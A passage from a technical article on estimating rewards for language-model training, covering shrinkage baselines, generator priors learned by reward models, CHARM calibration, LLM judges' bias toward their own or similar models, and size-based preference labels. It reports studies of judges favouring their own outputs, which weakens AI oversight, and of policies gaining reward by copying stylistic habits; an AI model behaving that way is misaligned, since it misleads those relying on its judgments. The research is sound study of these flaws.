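| 8 | 65.5% | 54.3% |
| 16 | 64.6% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 62.9% |

The advantage disappears as groups grow, which fits the theory. The size of the lead at eight answers is less certain, because GRPO did worse with eight answers than with four, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

On shuffled data, EBPO averaged 60.0% with four answers per prompt, so most of its lead over GRPO depended on sorting by topic. With the larger Qwen3-14B, EBPO on shuffled data scored 59.9%, the same as GRPO. These comparisons aren't exact, because GRPO trained on the sorted data, but they support the earlier point that shrinkage works best among similar things.

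*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a project on operations research problems, used a cruder penalty for failed groups, replacing the group mean with a constant of 0.1 whenever no answer earned a positive reward. Accuracy rose faster at first, but responses eventually grew to 2.3 times the length of those from ordinary training, and the policy's choices became more random. EBPO's penalty depends on the average reward and applies the same formula to every group, so it won't necessarily fail in the same way.

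### A prompt's own history

Training often goes through the same prompts several times, so an estimator can also use the policy's earlier results on a prompt. These may be better evidence of the prompt's difficulty than results on other prompts. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026) shrink toward these earlier results in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

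Their method keeps two counts for each prompt, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures, both starting at 1. After $N$ new answers, $S$ of them correct, the counts become

$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda\alpha+S,\qquad \beta \leftarrow \lambda\beta+N-S,$$

and the baseline is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The discount factor $\lambda$ determines how quickly old results lose influence, which matters because the policy keeps changing. If $H$ is the sum of the old counts, the shrinkage weight on the past is $\lambda H/(\lambda H+N)$.

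This separates easy prompts from hard ones when every answer fails. With a discount factor of 0.5 and eight answers per round, if the policy fails all eight in each of three rounds, the baseline falls to 0.01 and further failures get an advantage close to zero. If it gets all eight right in the first round and all eight wrong in the second, the baseline is 0.34, so each failure gets a clearly negative advantage.

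The method's average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 3.4 points higher than GRPO's for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.3 points higher for one with 8 billion. On three tests of other subjects, it was 10.1 and 8.3 points higher. Kim's group chose the discount factor for each model partly from its results on the mathematics tests, which somewhat favours the method. The method also needed looser limits on the size of updates, but the same limits did not help GRPO.

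Old results can also bias the estimates. When they were not discounted, the smaller model scored 26.3% on the mathematics tests, slightly below GRPO's 26.6%. Its success rates were still changing quickly, so early failures made the estimates too low. The best discount factor was 0.5 for that model and 0.75 for the larger one, whose success rates settled sooner.

Kim and colleagues also tried an empirical Bayes prior shared by all prompts. It estimated success rates more accurately than the raw group mean and needed no discount factor. Using the prompt's own history was more accurate still at its best setting, with a mean squared error of 0.0083. The comparison covers only the accuracy of the estimates. Because a prompt has no history the first time the policy sees it, a shared prior could help then, and Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two.

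### Shrinking a baseline and shrinking a reward

Kim's method, the shrinkage baseline and EBPO all shrink $b$ and leave each response's own reward unchanged, even though Kim's title refers to reward estimation. The hierarchical prior in the example with models A, B and C instead shrinks $r$.

When two answers to a prompt have rewards of 8 and 7, subtracting any shared baseline leaves the first one point ahead. Leave-one-out baselines differ a little between answers, but they widen all the gaps on a prompt by the same factor, so the order stays the same. In the table for the legal question, the factor is 1.33 for RLOO and 1.1 with shrinkage. A poor baseline can make all the answers to a prompt look too good or too bad, but it can't favour one because of which model wrote it. In the usual setting, the policy writes the whole group, so all the answers come from the same model anyway.

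Now suppose we shrink each reward toward its generator's average, with the earlier weight of 0.75. Model B's answer, rated 8, gets 6.13 as before. An answer by model A rated 7 keeps its 7, because that is A's average. A's answer now ranks above B's, and no baseline shared by the two answers can restore the original order. Because this correction depends on which model wrote the response, it doesn't average out of the update as a baseline does.

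Shrinking rewards toward the prompt's average is milder. If every answer has the same weight, it multiplies all the gaps between rewards on that prompt by $1-B$ and preserves the order of the answers. If the algorithm then divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, the scaling cancels out.

The drawback of a baseline's neutrality is that it doesn't reduce the noise in a response's own reward. In the example, every advantage still contains the rater's error, which has a variance of 3. A shrunken baseline improves the estimate of how well the policy usually does on a prompt, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular 8 came from a good answer or a generous rater.

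### One threshold for many prompts

Task averages matter more when responses to different prompts have to meet the same standard. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate only responses with a reward estimate of at least 7, and each estimate gives a weight of 0.6 to the task's average rating and 0.4 to the response's own rating. Legal answers average 5.5, and answers to easier questions average 6.5. A rating of 8 then becomes an estimate of 6.5 for a legal answer and 7.1 for an answer to an easier question, so the developer keeps only the second. A legal answer needs a rating of 9.25 to pass, while an answer to an easier question needs 7.75.

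If legal answers really are worse, these estimates are more accurate on average than single ratings, but the training data will contain few legal answers. If raters are simply stricter about law, the prior adds to that bias. Keeping the best answers to each prompt avoids both problems, because all the candidates for a prompt share the same task average.

A reward model trained on comparisons is trained only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so its scores for one prompt may all be too high or too low together. Subtracting a baseline taken from the same prompt removes this shift, which a threshold shared across prompts would leave in place.

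Filters on success rates also compare prompts. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a common rule that keeps a prompt only if the policy gets at least one answer right and at least one wrong. With groups of eight answers, a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time is dropped in 43% of groups, and its average success rate in the remaining groups is 17.6%. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that a group's mean success rate is correct on average over all groups, but among mixed groups it is too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. Correct answers to hard prompts therefore get too little credit in these groups.

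The discarded groups would have zero advantages under RLOO anyway, but a shrunken baseline gives negative advantages to groups in which every answer fails, so discarding those groups removes part of the update. The filter therefore introduces bias that Zeng's leave-one-out construction avoids.

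## Model averages inside trained reward models and judges

A shrunken baseline doesn't change the rewards of individual responses, but those rewards may already be pulled toward generator averages. A reward model's input doesn't name the model that wrote the response, but the text may reveal it. If it does, the reward model can learn which generators usually win and raise or lower the scores of responses that resemble their work, which amounts to a prior over generators whose strength nobody has chosen.

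A little information is enough to identify which model produced an output. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten language models to pick the 20 most useful story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models wrote no text, so their style could not identify them. A simple classifier still identified the right model from its picks 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A full response contains many more clues, such as recurring phrases and formatting.

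The usual training objective also rewards a network for using these clues. In the three-model example, a rater who scores one answer by model A and one by model B prefers A's about 70% of the time. Suppose a network can tell which model wrote an answer but can't judge content at all. It minimises its loss by scoring every answer by A 0.86 points above every answer by B, which makes it agree with the raters on about 70% of pairs.

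### What reward models learn about generators

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model 25 times on different parts of the PRISM data. Each preference pair was in the training data of 20 runs and missing from the other five. All pairs from one participant went in or out together, so the network could not learn a person's taste from that person's other pairs. For each pair, they computed

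$$\text{counterfactual memorisation}=\bar p_{\text{in}}-\bar p_{\text{out}},$$

where $\bar p_{\text{in}}$ is the average probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice in the runs that included the pair, and $\bar p_{\text{out}}$ is the same average for the runs that did not. A difference near zero means that the network predicts the choice about as well without having seen it. A large difference means that it gets the pair right only by memorising it.

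To find out which pairs need memorising, Verhoeven and her or his co-authors would need to know what the pairs have in common.

They therefore described each pair by features such as the rater's margin of preference, the difference in length, the tone, and which of PRISM's 21 generators wrote each response. They used a small neural network to predict the two averages and their difference from these features, and SHAP, a standard attribution method, to measure how much each group of features contributed to the predictions. The table gives the average size of that contribution for the three strongest groups.

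| Feature group | Pair in training | Pair held out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator identity | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Rater's margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Generator identity had the most influence in all three columns. The reward models ranked the generators much as the participants did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85. They had learned the generators' usual order and had to memorise the exceptions. When a usually better generator lost a comparison, the reward models did moderately worse on training pairs and much worse on unseen pairs, especially if the winner was one of the least popular generators.

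Reinforcement learning produces new responses, so the results for unseen pairs are the relevant ones. They resemble the effect of an explicit prior, which lowers the estimate for model B's brilliant answer because B wrote it. Some of these errors are not real mistakes, however, because the study compares the reward model with a single rater's choice. In the three-model example, when one rater prefers an answer by B to an answer by A, B's answer is truly better only about 30% of the time, so a reward model that sides with A is right more often than the rater. PRISM has no repeated ratings to separate B's real successes from the rater's noise, so the study can't show whether the learned prior is too strong.

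The attributions also describe only associations and do not establish what causes the reward models' errors. When each feature group was used alone to predict results for unseen pairs, generator identity explained only 12% of the variation and the rater's margin explained 30%. The main experiments used a Llama model with one billion parameters, and averages over five held-out runs per pair are noisy. A smaller check with a three-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions, but Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models with more than ten billion parameters.

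Such shortcuts can also arise without a mixture of generators. In a second dataset, Community Alignment, one Llama model wrote all the responses, so the reward models could not use generator identity. They did much worse on unseen pairs from less educated participants, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

Some clues to a generator's identity are stylistic, and reward models can overvalue them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or more jargon-heavy, while trying to keep everything else the same. On these controlled pairs, the strength of these features correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and at +0.36 with a reward model's. Training data can favor such features only slightly. When only one of two training responses contained jargon, annotators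 chose it 54.4% of the time, yet on the controlled jargon pairs the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

A learned prior therefore treats new models differently than an explicit prior does. The explicit prior starts model C at the overall average of 6 because C has no ratings. A reward model starts C at about the score it gives similar text. C gets a high score from the beginning if it writes like a popular incumbent, but it may get a low one if it writes well in an unfamiliar style.

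### CHARM: moving a generator's average

Outside evidence can correct a reward model that has learned the wrong average for a generator. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the average scores that five reward models gave to generators with those generators' Arena scores. The two agreed well overall, but some generators scored far above their Arena standing. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model with extra training on preferences. Many of the other overvalued models had also had such training, which suggests that the bias favours a class of models rather than a single model.

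CHARM, short for Chatbot Arena calibrated reward modelling, corrects the overvalued generator $O$ relative to a reference generator $R$. It first converts their Arena scores into an expected win rate,

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_R-E_O)/400}}.$$

Gemma's score was 1216 and that of the reference, GPT-4o-mini, was 1273, so Gemma should win 42% of comparisons. Both models then answer the same 20,000 prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. For prompt $i$, let these scores be $s_i^O$ and $s_i^R$. CHARM looks for an offset $\Delta$ that makes the reward model's average win probability match the Arena's:

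$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(s_i^O+\Delta-s_i^R\big)\approx P.$$

For an overvalued generator, $\Delta$ is negative. CHARM adds it to the scores of all Gemma's responses, labels whichever answer now scores higher as the preferred one, and trains the reward model on these labels for one epoch. The final reward model needs no offset and no information about which model wrote a response.

Zhu's group measures the initial bias by the mismatch degree, the gap between the two win rates divided by the larger of $P$ and $1-P$. The most biased reward model, from the Skywork series, had a mismatch of 0.639, so it gave Gemma a win rate of about 79%. The table shows average accuracy on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to choose between answers that differ subtly in content and widely in style. As a control, each reward model also trained on the same answers with labels from its uncorrected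 scores.

| Reward model | Mismatch | Original | Control | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

BTRM's scores fell by 0.3 points on both RM-Bench and RewardBench's hard chat questions, but it had little bias to correct, since its estimate of Gemma's win rate was about 51%. The Mistral reward model gained no more than its control on RM-Bench. On the same RewardBench questions, it improved from 60.5 to 65.1, while the control reached 62.5. Skywork gained the most, and its accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions rose from 68.7 to 73.9.

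Zhu and colleagues also calibrated the Skywork model with eleven pairs of generators. A pair's mismatch correlated at 0.747 with the resulting gain on RM-Bench. Calibrating with pairs that had almost no mismatch changed little, so measuring the mismatch is an easy way to check whether calibration is worthwhile.

A generator can be overvalued more on some tasks than on others. When Zhu's group fitted a separate offset for each of six kinds of prompt, the Skywork model reached 72.3, compared with 71.4 for a single offset in the same experiment. The mismatch ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. In the earlier decomposition of a rating, separate offsets correct generator-by-task effects as well as the generator effect.

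Unlike shrinkage, CHARM's offset moves a generator's average score without changing the spread around it. Suppose a reward model gives B's responses an average of 7 instead of 5.5, and scores two of them 8.5 and 6.5. An offset of −1.5 changes these scores to 7 and 5, which are still two points apart. Shrinkage that puts a weight of 0.75 on 5.5 would change the original scores to 6.25 and 5.75, which are only half a point apart. The offset corrects an error shared by all of B's scores but doesn't reduce the noise in each one.

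Before calibration, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones, and afterwards only 0.6 times as often. Bold text also went from more common in the preferred answers to less common. The new labels penalise Gemma's habits wherever they occur. Retraining on them corrects the reward model's earlier bias towards those habits, but may also lower the scores of good answers from other generators that share them.

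CHARM also inherits any error in the Arena scores, a familiar risk when statisticians adjust estimates to match a trusted total. If voters overrate a generator by 50 points because they like its style, the calibrated reward model will overrate it too. Small errors may not affect accuracy much. When later Arena scores narrowed the gap between Gemma and GPT-4o-mini from 57 points to 38, the expected win rate rose from 42% to 45%, and the RM-Bench result changed only from 71.5 to 71.4. New models are a harder problem because they have no votes. Arena's provisional scores for them come from a reward model, so calibrating to those scores would transfer one reward model's learned averages to another.

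Training directly on Arena votes worked less well than using Arena scores. After one epoch on 55,000 comparisons, the Skywork model's RM-Bench average fell to 60.4 and its mismatch was still 0.459. Zhu and colleagues explain that such data contain few comparisons involving the models that need correcting, while an Arena score also draws on indirect comparisons through other models.

### Judges that favour related models

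Many generator averages come from language models acting as judges, so a judge's bias toward itself or similar models can enter the prior. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called this possibility "self-enhancement bias" but had too little data to tell whether it existed. The bias is hard to identify because a judge may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better.

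Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases in which a judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer by another model, and checked whether the judge voted for that answer as readily. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, which suggests that judges mostly make mistakes on questions they find hard, whoever wrote the answers. Some bias remained; for example, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of its vote on average, 19 points more than it gave comparable wrong answers by other models. The control may also hide part of the bias if some replacement answers came from models that resemble the judge.

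Another solution is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers in 9,312 trials, with no model judging its own text. They compared how different judges treated the same family's answers and found that Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the effect ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would suggest a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, but that comparison is confounded by quality, since Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

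Recent commercial models show the same tendency. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and rank all eight anonymous answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B, the model with the weakest answers. About an eighth of the average gap would arise because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. Physicians have not yet finished rating the answers, so it is unclear whose rankings are closer to clinical quality.

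Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias in a test on 200 of the questions. The bias was 1.24 places with hidden names and 1.15 with visible ones. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to shared style, formatting or ways of reasoning. Awuni and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and that accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. The story-element experiment is also consistent with this explanation. It involved no generated text, and the bias disappeared after Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. In the same experiment, however, telling a judge that a selection was its own raised the score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point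 scale, compared with saying that it came from another model.

Choosing a judge from outside the group of generators doesn't prevent bias either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between models by how often they gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, after adjusting for their accuracy. Nine judges marked free-form answers from other models as right or wrong. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to them, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

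Shrinkage passes part of a judge's bias on to individual responses. Suppose a judge overrates B by half a point, and an estimator combines that judge's average for B with an unbiased human rating of one response. With a shrinkage weight of 0.75, the estimate is 0.375 points too high on average. Shrinkage still reduces the mean squared error, from 3 for the rating alone to 0.89, but it gives each of B's responses an advantage absent from the human ratings. UltraFeedback relied on GPT-4 alone for its scores, so any bias of this kind in GPT-4 affects all the averages computed from them.

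### Prior or confounder

The studies of judges treat a generator's average quality as a *confounder*, something that has to be removed before the effect of interest becomes visible. A hierarchical prior does the opposite and uses the average as evidence about each response. The difference is easiest to see in a model that contains both a generator effect and a score for the text. If generator $i$ wrote response $y_1$ and generator $j$ wrote $y_2$, the log-odds that a rater prefers $y_1$ are

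$$(\alpha_i-\alpha_j)+f(x,y_1)-f(x,y_2).$$

The function $f$ scores the text, and each generator has its own number, $\alpha$. An estimator that uses the generator as a prior includes $\alpha$ when it scores a response. One that treats the generator as a confounder includes $\alpha$ during training, so that $f$ doesn't have to account for some generators usually winning, and then scores responses with $f$ alone.

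Whether to keep $\alpha$ depends on what it contains. If one generator makes fewer factual errors than others and $f$ can't detect those errors, dropping $\alpha$ discards information about quality. If raters just like that generator's bold headings, keeping $\alpha$ rewards formatting. The comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases. They also don't guarantee that $\alpha$ and $f$ are separated, because a large network can identify the generator from the text and put the whole generator effect into $f$. Training on pairs of responses from the same generator avoids this because $\alpha$ cancels out, but such pairs provide no direct evidence about how to compare different generators.

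Style control is a more selective correction that removes only the stylistic part of the generator effect. Arena can add differences in length and formatting to its Bradley–Terry model, so that a language model's score no longer includes what these features explain. Bharadwaj's group instead corrects the reward model by training it on extra pairs in which the rejected response is artificially padded or flattering. This reduced disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the bias toward long answers varies between model families, so a correction tuned for one provider's judge may not work for another's.

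When the generator of an existing response is known, the generator's average is useful evidence of the response's quality. But a reward model for reinforcement learning will score a policy whose writing changes during training, so the old averages may no longer apply. If the reward model has learned to give higher scores to the habits of popular generators, the policy can earn more reward by copying those habits without writing better answers.

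### Counting the generator twice

A developer may want to add an explicit prior to a reward model's scores, since these are noisy too. If the reward model has already learned the generators' averages, the combined estimate counts them twice. Suppose its scores happen to equal the best estimates from the three-model example, with a quarter of the weight on evidence about the response and three quarters on its generator's average. If the developer treats the scores as raw ratings and applies a weight of 0.75 again, the total weight on the average becomes

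$$1-(1-0.75)(1-0.75)=0.9375.$$

The table shows what this does to responses by A and B for which the direct evidence is an 8.

| Estimate | A's response | B's response | Gap left between B's responses | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk once | 7.25 | 6.13 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Shrunk twice | 7.06 | 5.66 | 6% | 0.89 |
| Averages only | 7.00 | 5.50 | 0% | 1.00 |

The mean squared error rises modestly and stays far below a raw rating's error of 3, so a check of overall accuracy could miss the problem. But the second round of shrinkage removes three quarters of the remaining difference between B's good and bad responses and widens the gap between A and B.

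To check for double counting, the developer can collect a small set of new human ratings and fit a regression that predicts them from the reward model's score and the generator's average. In the example, the average gets a coefficient of zero because the score already gives it the right weight. A positive coefficient means some further shrinkage would help. If the reward model had put 90% of the weight on the average instead of 75%, the best combination would be 2.5 times the score minus 1.5 times the average. That combination would move scores away from the generator's average to undo part of the learned prior.

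The new ratings must not have contributed to the reward model or to the averages, since shared errors would distort the coefficients. They should also come from people, or at least from judges unrelated to the generators. Otherwise the regression may give the average extra weight only because the judge and the reward model have similar preferences.

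## Labelling preferences by generator alone

At a shrinkage weight of 1, every response gets its generator's average score, regardless of its own ratings. If two models answer the same prompt, the response from the model with the higher average always wins. Developers who know which model is better can therefore produce preference data without any ratings. They have both models answer each prompt and mark the stronger model's response as preferred without reading either response.

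The accuracy of such a label depends on the gap $g$ between the two models' averages. In the running example, true quality has a variance of 1 within each model, so the difference between two responses varies around $g$ with a variance of 2. The stronger model's response is better with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table compares this label with a label from one rating of each response, and with one that combines the ratings and the averages at the best weight, 0.75.

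| Gap between averages | Generator only | Ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 68% | 70% |
| 1 | 76% | 70% | 78% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 73% | 86% |

When model A's average quality is 1.5 points higher than model B's, always labelling A's response as preferred is correct 86% of the time, compared with 73% for labels based on a single rating of each response. Combining the ratings with the model averages is barely more accurate than using the averages alone. When the gap is 0.5 points, single ratings give more accurate labels than the model averages do.

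### Labels from model size and from prompts

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this idea in ALMoST, a method described in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*. Five versions of the LLaMA model answered about 10,000 questions. The version assumed to be best had 30 billion parameters and three carefully written example conversations in its prompt, and the one assumed to be worst had 7 billion parameters and one standard example. This assumed order determined every label. A reward model trained on about 13,700 of the resulting pairs agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on 65.2% of test pairs, compared with 71.8% for one trained on 43,835 human comparisons.

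The method also relied on two filters, in addition to the order. The first removed evasive answers and pairs in which the preferred response was suspiciously short. Without it, accuracy fell to 55.5%, below the 59.4% that always choosing the longer response would have scored. The second kept only pairs on which a reward model trained on data from a question-and-answer site agreed with the label. Without it, accuracy was 63.3%.

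Ranking the generators by size alone would also have put some of them in the wrong order. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model with the careful examples won 52 of 160 comparisons against a common opponent, while the 30-billion-parameter model with standard examples won 39.

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had the same model write both responses and changed only the prompt. For example, one prompt asked for a harmless answer and the other for a harmful one, and they automatically labelled the first answer as preferred. The "generator" here is a model together with its prompt. They advise keeping the two prompts almost identical in form, so that the answers differ in little besides the intended quality.

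They also tested whether reading the answers would improve the labels. They had the model that wrote each pair judge it, trained a second policy on the new labels, and asked GPT-4 to compare the two policies. On requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the prompt-based labels 86% of the time when a 7-billion-parameter model had written and judged the answers, but 47% when a 30-billion-parameter model had. This fits the formula for the shrinkage weight, which gives a less noisy judge more weight relative to the prior.

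### Delta learning

Both methods use the labels to train a reward model. More recent work often skips that step and uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the policy's starting version.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed that neither generator has to be better than the policy. They had two small Qwen 2.5 models answer the prompts used to train Tülu 3, an open model, and labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Tülu 3's developers had instead used GPT-4o to choose among responses from much larger models. The table gives the policy's average score on 11 benchmarks after DPO.

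| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.2 |
| Small models' answers, labelled by size | 63.4 |
| The same answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, labelled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The larger Qwen model scored 57.5, about the same as the starting policy. Even pairs from models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, which scored 45.8 and 34.3, raised the policy to 59.3. In a separate experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 63.9 to 56.1 when it imitated the preferred answers from weaker models, but rose to 64.5 when DPO also used the rejected ones.

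Labels assigned by model size agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. In the running example, a gap of about 1.2 would make the label right that often. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so 80.5% is not the labels' true accuracy.

*Olmo 3* (2025) used this method to train the reasoning models in the Olmo 3 family of open models, pairing answers by Qwen3 32B with answers by Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts. Training the policy further to imitate the 32B model's answers made it worse, but DPO on the pairs improved the 7B model on many tests. Its score rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 67.8 to 75.1 on a coding test, but fell by two points on MATH and on following precise instructions. There were too few open reasoning models to build a varied pool of answers for a judge to compare. Such a pool existed for the ordinary chat models, so the developers combined size labels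 with GPT-judged pairs and found that each added to the gains from the other.

Labelling solutions by the size of the model that wrote them can also replace checking the answers. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematical solutions by s1-7B, marked as better than those by s1-3B. The model improved about as much as when they trained it on solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 and used a program to check which were correct. Using stronger generators than s1-7B made little difference in mathematics but steadily improved results in science and coding.

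### Why wrong labels can cancel out

When B writes the better answer, the label pushes the policy in the wrong direction. But A's responses are still 1.5 points better than B's on average, including the mislabelled pairs. Over 200 pairs, this difference has a standard error of only 0.1. If the difference were 0.5 points, the developer would need nine times as many pairs to estimate it with the same relative precision.

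Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for simple classifiers. Each model is a vector of weights, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its vector and the correct one. With $\theta_c$ for the stronger generator and $\theta_r$ for the weaker, the average update moves the policy in the direction of

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

Errors the generators share cancel in this difference. If the remaining errors point in random directions, then in a high-dimensional space they are nearly perpendicular to the policy's own errors and do little harm. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of generator pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a policy that is already 80% accurate.

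Fairly noisy labels seem to be enough in practice. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked preference labels based on model size against known answers. When only one of the two responses to a mathematics problem was correct, the larger model had written it only about two thirds of the time. Training on the pairs still raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four reasoning tests by 0.8 to 4.7 points. However, in at least three quarters of the pairs both answers were right or both were wrong, so the accuracy of most labels is unknown.

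Some of the gain may not depend on correct labels. Lee's group had one model write all the solutions and tried every combination of right and wrong answers. The policy's mathematics score rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four combinations, even when they marked a wrong solution as better than a right one. Those labels may not have been entirely wrong, because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain better reasoning. But in a test by Geng's group, reversing the labels lowered the policy's average from 63.9 to 63.2, while the usual order raised it to 64.3.

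### Close generators and wrong orders

To find out how large the gap has to be, Geng's group built datasets from all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score samples of their answers from 1 to 5. Policies improved more as the gap in average scores grew, up to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. Two pairs made the policy worse, both of them pairs in which the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were labelled as better than those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The small gap may be only part of the reason, as Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were so much better than the policy's own that training discouraged good behaviour.

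A larger model is not always a more useful source of preferred answers, even within one family. Sun's group labelled answers from a 7-billion-parameter version of ZeroSearch, a model trained to look up information, as better than those from a 3-billion-parameter version. The resulting policy scored 1.3 points lower on a test of multi-step questions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two versions were trained on tasks of different difficulty and so differed in more than skill.

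The assumed order is wrong for the newcomer C, whose true average is 8 but whose estimate starts at 6, one point below A's. A developer who relies on these estimates always marks A's response as preferred over C's, and the label is right only 24% of the time. Adding more pairs makes the policy more confident in the wrong direction. The same happens on any kind of task where the usual order reverses. Because nobody reads the responses, nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

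### Learning who wrote it

Even when the order is right, the labels reward recognising the generator more than judging quality. A perfect judge of quality would reproduce 86% of the labels for A and B, but a network that could tell their writing apart would reproduce all of them. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out that the reward that best explains such labels is

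$$\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected generators would write response $y$. This reward measures how typical the response is of one generator compared with the other. Quality counts only as one of the things that distinguish them.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single habit predicts the label. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen generator's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected generator's, guessing from that feature alone is right with probability

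$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the labels always prefer generator A to generator B, and A uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and B in 40%, a reward model that simply prefers bullet points, guessing at random when both answers or neither have them, will agree with 75% of the labels on average. Unlike the errors in individual labels, the difference in habits has the same sign throughout the dataset, so it doesn't average out.

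Length was one such clue in their data. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger of two Gemma models did so in 87%. In a dataset where an AI judge had chosen among responses from many models, the preferred response was longer only 55% of the time. Responses from two OLMo 2 models hardly differed in length, but a simple classifier that used only formatting still scored the larger model's mathematics answers above the smaller one's 83% of the time, and it did so every time for another pair chosen as an extreme example.

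Training on the judged dataset raised a small OLMo 2 model's average score on four tests by 4.80 points, while training on datasets from single pairs of generators lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Yet policies trained on single pairs learned to separate chosen from rejected responses much more reliably. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that these policies were exploiting patterns typical of the generators.

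This conflicts with the results of Geng's group, whose size labels matched judged data on both Tülu 3 and a larger OLMo 2 model. The two groups used different generators, policies and tests, and neither has shown which difference explains the conflict. Geng's relabelling experiment doesn't rule out the shortcut, because GPT-4o left 80.5% of the labels unchanged, and a network that recognised the generator perfectly would still have predicted that share correctly.

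Using more generators weakens the shortcut, since a model whose response is preferred in one pair can be rejected in another. Curci's group sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores and always preferred the response from the higher tier. Compared with using single pairs of models, this raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one policy, from 0.82 to 2.00 for a second and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third. A fourth showed no improvement. Three of the benchmarks used for sorting were also among the final tests, which may have raised the scores slightly. The results were still well below those from judged data.

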